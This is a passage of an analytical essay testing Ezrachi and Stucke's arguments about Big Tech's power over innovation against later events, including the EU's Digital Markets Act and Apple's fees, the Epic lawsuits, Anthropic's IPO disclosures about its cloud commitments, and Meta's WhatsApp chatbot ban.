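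The DMA requires Apple to let iPhone users install apps and app stores from outside its App Store, although Apple may take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple must also let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the obligations applied from March 2024.

Apple allowed other app stores on the iPhone but introduced a Core Technology Fee for developers who accepted the terms required to use them. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), the fee was €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. An advertising-funded app with 10 million first annual installations would owe €4.5 million a year, even if it earned less than that. The stores themselves owed the fee from the first installation, and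 AltStore PAL, one of the earliest, initially charged its users €1.50 a year to cover it. Apple thus formally opened the iPhone while creating the sort of friction the book describes.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about outside offers. In July 2026 Apple lost its court challenge to its gatekeeper designation over iOS and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). In August Apple (2026) announced new terms, in force since 1 October, which it said "resolve Apple's disagreements with the Commission" over business terms and alternative distribution.

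Under these terms, Apple replaces the fee per installation with a 5 per cent commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store, so the developer of a free app funded by advertising owes nothing for leaving the store. Inside the store, Apple takes 26 per cent of sales through its own payment system, 20 per cent if the app uses another processor and 15 per cent if it links to an outside website. On a €10 purchase, a developer saves 60 cents by switching processor or €1.10 by sending customers to its website, but must cover the cost of processing the payment out of that saving.

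Aptoide, a Portuguese app store with a clear interest in the matter, welcomed the change. Ezrachi and Stucke count it among their Tech Pirates and describe it as a victim of Google's dark patterns. Aptoide's chief executive, Paulo Trezentos, told Xinhua that dropping the fee per installation could make competition fairer between developers with different business models.

Others think the Commission gave in. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, likes the simpler terms but suspects that the EU "got tricked or surrendered". He quotes a critic who objects that Apple still has ultimate control over developers' dealings with users. Every app must still go through Apple's review, called notarization, wherever users get it. The review helps stop malware, but Apple could also use it to block an app like Disconnect's. The DMA requires security measures to be necessary, but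 this limits Apple only if the Commission is willing to challenge its judgement.

This episode supports the duck-hunting argument fairly well. Apple complied with the rule against exclusion but replaced exclusion with a charge. The charge fell after the Commission kept pressing, so a law based on past conduct had some effect on a new tactic, but nearly 31 months passed between the start of the obligations and the new terms. Lower fees benefit developers, but the book's claim was about innovation, and nobody has yet shown that iPhone users in Europe now get inventions they would otherwise have missed.

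The DMA required the Commission to evaluate the law by May 2026 and every three years after that, and it allows the Commission to update some obligations after a market investigation, without new legislation. In the first evaluation, the Commission had to consider whether the requirement that messaging services work with competing ones should extend to social networks. This would let people leave Facebook and still reach their friends there, which would weaken the hold on users that the book blames for toxic innovation.

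### Epic's cases in the United States

American courts have dealt with the same practices through lawsuits by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Epic sued Apple and Google in August 2020, after they removed the game from their app stores for offering its own payment system.

Ezrachi and Stucke cite the failure of Epic's federal antitrust claims against Apple as proof of how hard it is to establish a monopoly in American courts. But in 2021 the judge used California's unfair competition law to order Apple to let developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links from January 2024 but charged a 27 per cent commission on most of the resulting purchases, compared with its usual 30. This saved a developer 30 cents on a $10 sale, which card processing fees could easily use up. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on such purchases.

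The appeals court upheld the contempt finding but left open the possibility of a lower fee. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15 per cent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. Apple now charges the same rate for outside links in the EU. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear Apple's appeal. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that the argument is due on 11 January 2027 and that links remain free of commission for now.

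Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order that never mentioned commissions, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. If Apple wins on this point, judges will have to anticipate each way around an order before they issue it, which Ezrachi and Stucke think policymakers do badly. Apple also disputes whether an order won by Epic alone can protect every other developer (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*). If it wins on that point, a Tech Pirate that can't afford to sue may get nothing from a richer company's victory. The DMA avoids some of this trouble because it covers all developers and expressly forbids circumvention.

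Epic did better against Google. In December 2023, a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps. The judge's order of October 2024 required Google to carry competing app stores inside the Play Store and give them access to its catalogue of apps for three years. This went well beyond permitting sideloading and directly addressed the friction that Disconnect had faced. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025, and that November Epic and Google asked the judge to replace parts of it with a settlement based on lower fees and easier installation of approved stores. The book's expectation that relief would come "too little and too late" was right about the delay but wrong about the scope of the Google order.

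### The American bills

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the DMA. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, introduced in 2021 by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products or discriminating against competitors in ways that materially harmed competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired in January 2023. Its sponsors reintroduced it later that year, and it expired again in January 2025.

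Stucke had compared the American stalemate to the Berlin Wall, which seemed permanent until the public brought it down, but public pressure did not rescue this bill. Because the bill never took effect, Ezrachi and Stucke's criticism that it aimed at the wrong conduct remains untested.

### Reception and the case against regulation

The press received the book well, by Ezrachi's account. He quotes The Guardian as calling it "remarkable" and urging British regulators to read it. The Financial Times put it on a list of books to read in 2022, though the listing does not assess its argument. Signed critical reviews are hard to find, so the most useful objections come from writing about the policy in general.

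An American policymaker told Ezrachi and Stucke that she had eaten cabbage every night as a teenager travelling through communist Eastern Europe, and that limiting companies' freedom would lead to the same diet. They reply, fairly, that central planning is not the only alternative to the Tech Barons.

A better objection is that the value principle would require regulators to make judgments outside economics. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022) observes that unease about large technology companies extends beyond economics to privacy, social harms and content moderation. The value principle would bring all of these into innovation policy. An official who decides whether a news feed destroys value is close to deciding what people should read, and such an open-ended test gives lobbyists many ways to influence the result. Ezrachi and Stucke describe the Tech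 Barons' lobbying at length, so they have more reason than most to prefer narrow rules.

Regulation could also reduce the reward for challenging a dominant company. Tirole (2022), in *Competition and the industrial challenge for the digital age*, notes that firms will lose money for years for the prospect of a future monopoly, as Amazon did. He also recognises that monopoly can mean high prices and little innovation. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-100 chance of winning a position worth $10 billion, which gives it an expected value of $100 million. If regulation cuts the prize to $8 billion, the expected value falls to $80 million if the odds stay the same but rises to $160 million if they double. Rules that open app stores are meant to improve the odds, but neither side has shown empirically whether they improve them enough to offset the smaller prize.

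Some drawbacks of EU regulation are already visible. Meta launched Threads, its competitor to Twitter, in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December, citing the complexity of complying with forthcoming laws. Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for such delays. But Threads gave people another option, so by Ezrachi and Stucke's own principle of diversity, the five-month delay was a loss.

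## Large technology firms' control of AI development

Ezrachi and Stucke want governments to act earlier on AI than the EU did on app stores, which it regulated long after Apple and Google had taken control of mobile phones. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, which a law journal accepted in April 2024 and published in 2025, they ask whether foundation models will displace the Tech Barons or strengthen them. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Ezrachi and Stucke leave both outcomes open, but they think it is far easier to keep a market competitive than to restore competition once it is lost.

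Better evidence came in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public and had to disclose much of what it owes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### From chips to applications

To build a foundation model, a developer needs specialised chips, data centres to run them in, training data and skilled engineers. The developer then offers the model to the public or sells access to other companies, which build applications on it. Stucke and Ezrachi's benchmark is a market in which several companies compete at each of these layers and none operates at more than one. In 2024, by contrast, Nvidia had about 80 per cent of the market for the specialised chips and could not meet demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 per cent of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, based on 2021 figures. Google also designed chips, trained its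 own models and built them into its own products.

A company that dominates one layer can gain power over the next. Developers had to wait months for computing power, so some became partners of a Tech Baron, which invested in them and got the money back as payment for its cloud services. Microsoft's chief executive said his company was "below them, above them, around them", referring to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He added that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to carry on.

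Stucke and Ezrachi expect application developers to become dependent too. When an app sends its users' requests to another company's model, that company receives data it can use to improve the model and attract more apps. Users also lose their saved preferences if the app switches models. OpenAI, Google and Meta restricted developers from using their models to build competing ones. A start-up could therefore use a Tech Baron's model to disrupt translation or legal work, but not to challenge the Tech Baron itself. If the Tech Baron later launched a competing app, it could remove the start-up's app from its store, withhold its best model or slow the model's responses.

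The part about data is weaker than the rest because OpenAI stopped training on business customers' requests by default in 2023, but the power to cut off an app does not depend on that data.

Stucke and Ezrachi acknowledge that several developments could prevent this outcome. Training might require less data and computing power, free models might catch up, and developers might switch easily between models. Most of the value might move from training models to running them, which cheaper chips can do. They cite the French company Mistral, which said it had trained a competitive model for about $22 million. Costs at the frontier have since risen. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

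Ezrachi and Stucke want authorities to assess a company's power over its whole ecosystem, and to act against tying and exclusion even before a market becomes concentrated. They repeat the book's call for public support for newcomers, and would consider structural separation more often than authorities do now. Structural separation means forbidding a company to own several layers of its ecosystem, but they do not specify which layers to separate. Making Google choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models would remove a conflict of interest, but might also lose the savings from designing chips and models together.

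### The case for the partnerships

*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the partnerships help new developers enter the market.

Regulators fear that a company could use its power over cloud computing to take over AI models. Barnett replies with an argument from the Chicago school of economics. Suppose customers will pay at most $100 for an AI service, and everything except the computing costs $40. A cloud monopolist can already charge $60 for the computing. Buying the model developer would not make customers pay more than $100, so the monopolist gains only if the purchase lowers costs or improves the service.

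Barnett accepts an exception when a company shuts out an equally efficient competitor by denying it supplies or a route to customers. His example is Microsoft, which gave away its browser and used restrictive contracts to keep Netscape's browser from reaching users, because Netscape threatened the position of Windows. This resembles the argument of *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation*, in which Netscape would be the Tech Pirate. Barnett therefore disagrees with Ezrachi and Stucke less about theory than about whether anything similar is happening in AI.

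Microsoft had money and data centres, and OpenAI had researchers. Ordinary venture capitalists might have refused to fund a company with such high costs and no proven way to make a profit. At first, OpenAI could buy cloud computing only from Microsoft. Microsoft exchanged this exclusivity for a right of first refusal in January 2025, then gave up that right in October 2025. By then OpenAI had licensed its chatbot to Apple, bought computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and begun to undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers.

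This is good evidence that Microsoft did not lock OpenAI in. But the cloud arrangement was still exclusive when regulators began to investigate it, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, during the investigations. If regulators' scrutiny helped to loosen the relationship, Barnett cannot use the looser terms to show that the scrutiny was unnecessary. His division of labour also describes Google poorly, since Google supplies chips and computing to Anthropic while training leading models itself.

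By the end of 2025, no authority in Barnett's survey of the United States, Britain and the EU had blocked or undone any of these partnerships. Several closed their inquiries without deciding whether the deal was harmful. Britain's competition authority found that Google's investment in Anthropic did not count as a merger it could review. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. Germany's authority decided that Microsoft could have carried out a merger by hiring most of the staff of Inflection AI, another model developer, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to proceed. The FTC demanded information from the companies and raised concerns about the partnerships in a January 2025 report.

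Barnett gives the Inflection deal too little attention. Microsoft paid an estimated $1 billion or more for Inflection's staff and a licence, and Google made a similar deal with Character.AI for an estimated $2.5 billion. Barnett suggests that such developers could not raise enough money to continue alone. He may be right, but each deal left one fewer independent team.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

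Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent at the time of the share sale. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports a further commitment of at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. This is the circular flow of money that Stucke and Ezrachi described, on a far larger scale. Spread evenly, the Amazon and Google minimums average about $27.5 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, though it was growing very fast.

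Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic but have no formal control over it, since their shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. But some of the investment is conditional. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's funding depends partly on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets.

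Anthropic now depends on these companies less for money than for computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. Its commitments for cloud services and chips run to as much as $750 billion. Some of this goes to companies outside the book's list of Tech Barons, such as the chip company Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of rent for equipment. In its first filing, Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts the first three companies' share at $269 billion, which leaves about $121 billion for SpaceXAI. Anthropic therefore has real alternatives to the Tech Barons, but SpaceXAI also trains competing models.

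Anthropic has come to rely on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach customers. Sales through their cloud marketplaces rose from 11 per cent of its revenue in 2023 to 44 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The three companies charge a fee on these sales and, Anthropic says, gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". This resembles the book's nowcasting radar, except that here the Tech Barons learn about a rival from the rival's own sales.

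Anthropic also warns investors that cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that any provider has done this. Google's incentives are mixed. Suppose Google gave Anthropic worse service, and Anthropic lost a customer who brought it $100 of profit. Google would lose $13.40 through its stake. Suppose it also lost $20 of profit on computing, and a new Gemini customer was worth $100 to it. Google would then gain only if the customer had more than about a one-in-three chance of moving to Gemini. The guaranteed payments reduce Google's loss, because Anthropic must pay the minimum even if its customers leave. Without the $20 loss, a chance of about one in seven would be enough. Anthropic has some protection, since it can end the contract if Google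 commits a serious breach and does not repair it.

OpenAI, which is still private, discloses less. When it restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investor newsletter AIStockWire, counts $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI, although some of the figures are upper limits. Microsoft's share is about a third, and Oracle, which is not one of the book's Tech Barons, has about $300 billion.

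### Did the Tech Barons suppress anyone?

OpenAI and Anthropic now rival Google at the frontier of AI, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in its share sale. Their success shows that the Tech Barons cannot simply suppress every company that threatens them. Google even sold computing power to OpenAI, although ChatGPT competes with its search engine. Refusing would have achieved little, because OpenAI could buy from Microsoft or Oracle instead.

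The book's idea of a value chain explains some of this. Amazon and Microsoft earn money by renting out computers, so an AI developer that needs enormous numbers of them strengthens that business. Claude is a sustaining innovation for Amazon's cloud division. ChatGPT is closer to a disruptive one for Google, because people who ask a chatbot their questions may see fewer search advertisements.

Stucke and Ezrachi weaken their argument when they treat the Tech Barons' "strategic partners" as extensions of those companies. Nearly every leading developer rents computing power from one of them, so on this view a developer's success would count as further entrenchment and its failure as suppression. A more useful test is whether a developer can act against its supplier's interests, as OpenAI did when it undercut Microsoft and moved much of its computing elsewhere.

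Barnett's account fits the entry of new companies better than it fits what happened next, because he measures independence mainly by whether contracts are exclusive. Anthropic can deal with every large cloud provider and still have few alternatives to them. Its bargaining position depends on those providers continuing to compete, and would weaken if they all reserved scarce chips for their own models.

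### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

A developer with enough computing power still has to reach users. Meta sells businesses a WhatsApp service for exchanging messages with customers, and several AI companies used it to offer chatbots in the app. In October 2025 Meta changed the service's terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots starting 15 January 2026, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp.

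Meta said that the chatbots strained a system designed for customer service, and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and websites. The second point holds for ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users elsewhere, but much less for start-ups such as Luzia, a Spanish company that had built its service around WhatsApp. If strain had been the only problem, Meta could have charged for the extra traffic.

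Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had placed Meta AI in WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend its ban on competing chatbots in Italy during the investigation, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to issue a similar order. In March Meta offered to readmit competing chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

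Meta thus offered to charge chatbot providers instead of excluding them, as Apple had done with app stores. The size of the fee matters. At five cents a message, for example, a chatbot that sent a user 20 messages a day would owe €30 a month for that user, which few free services could afford. But the Italian authority acted within about ten weeks of the new terms, before the ban applied to existing chatbots. Temporary orders of this kind answer the book's complaint about late enforcement better than fines that arrive years later.

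In September 2025, the judge in the American search case against Google barred exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app as well as for search. The Justice Department had first asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers but withdrew that request, as Barnett notes.

### More developers, more racing

The diversity principle suggests that governments should want more AI developers, and Stucke and Ezrachi argue that safety is one reason. When millions of applications rely on one model, a flaw in it can reach all of their users, and the model's owner largely decides how safe the technology will be. In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk said the company was founded for a similar reason, to provide a counterweight to Google.

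But Stucke and Ezrachi also warn that competition can push companies to release models before they have dealt with the risks. They call this "toxic competition" and fear a race to the bottom. OpenAI is an example, since it was meant to be a counterweight to large technology firms but became one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

Anthropic is under the same pressure, even though it presents itself as committed to safety. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also takes Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Greater independence from Google and Amazon would remove the pressure to grow fast that comes from funding tied to revenue, but not the pressure from competitors.

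The number of developers may matter less than how closely matched they are. Two evenly matched companies can race as hard as six, so reducing six to two could sacrifice most of the diversity for little gain in safety. A single developer with a long lead could test its models for longer without falling behind, but customers would have no other supplier if it chose not to.

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to delay their products for testing, because rivals who do so risk breaking the rules against restricting output. A testing requirement that applies to every developer avoids this problem, since obeying it puts no company at a disadvantage. Stucke and Ezrachi favour regulation that would produce a "race to the top", but they do not say what it should require. They also report the usual objection, that countries with strict rules will fall behind countries without them.

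Some measures that would help newcomers also carry risks. A developer that publishes its model lets others build on it without permission, but cannot take the model back if someone misuses it. Stucke and Ezrachi accept that safety can justify keeping parts of a model secret. They object more strongly to terms that forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models, and they think these terms go beyond safety. The terms protect the owner's revenue, but they also discourage competitors from copying a model's abilities without its safeguards.
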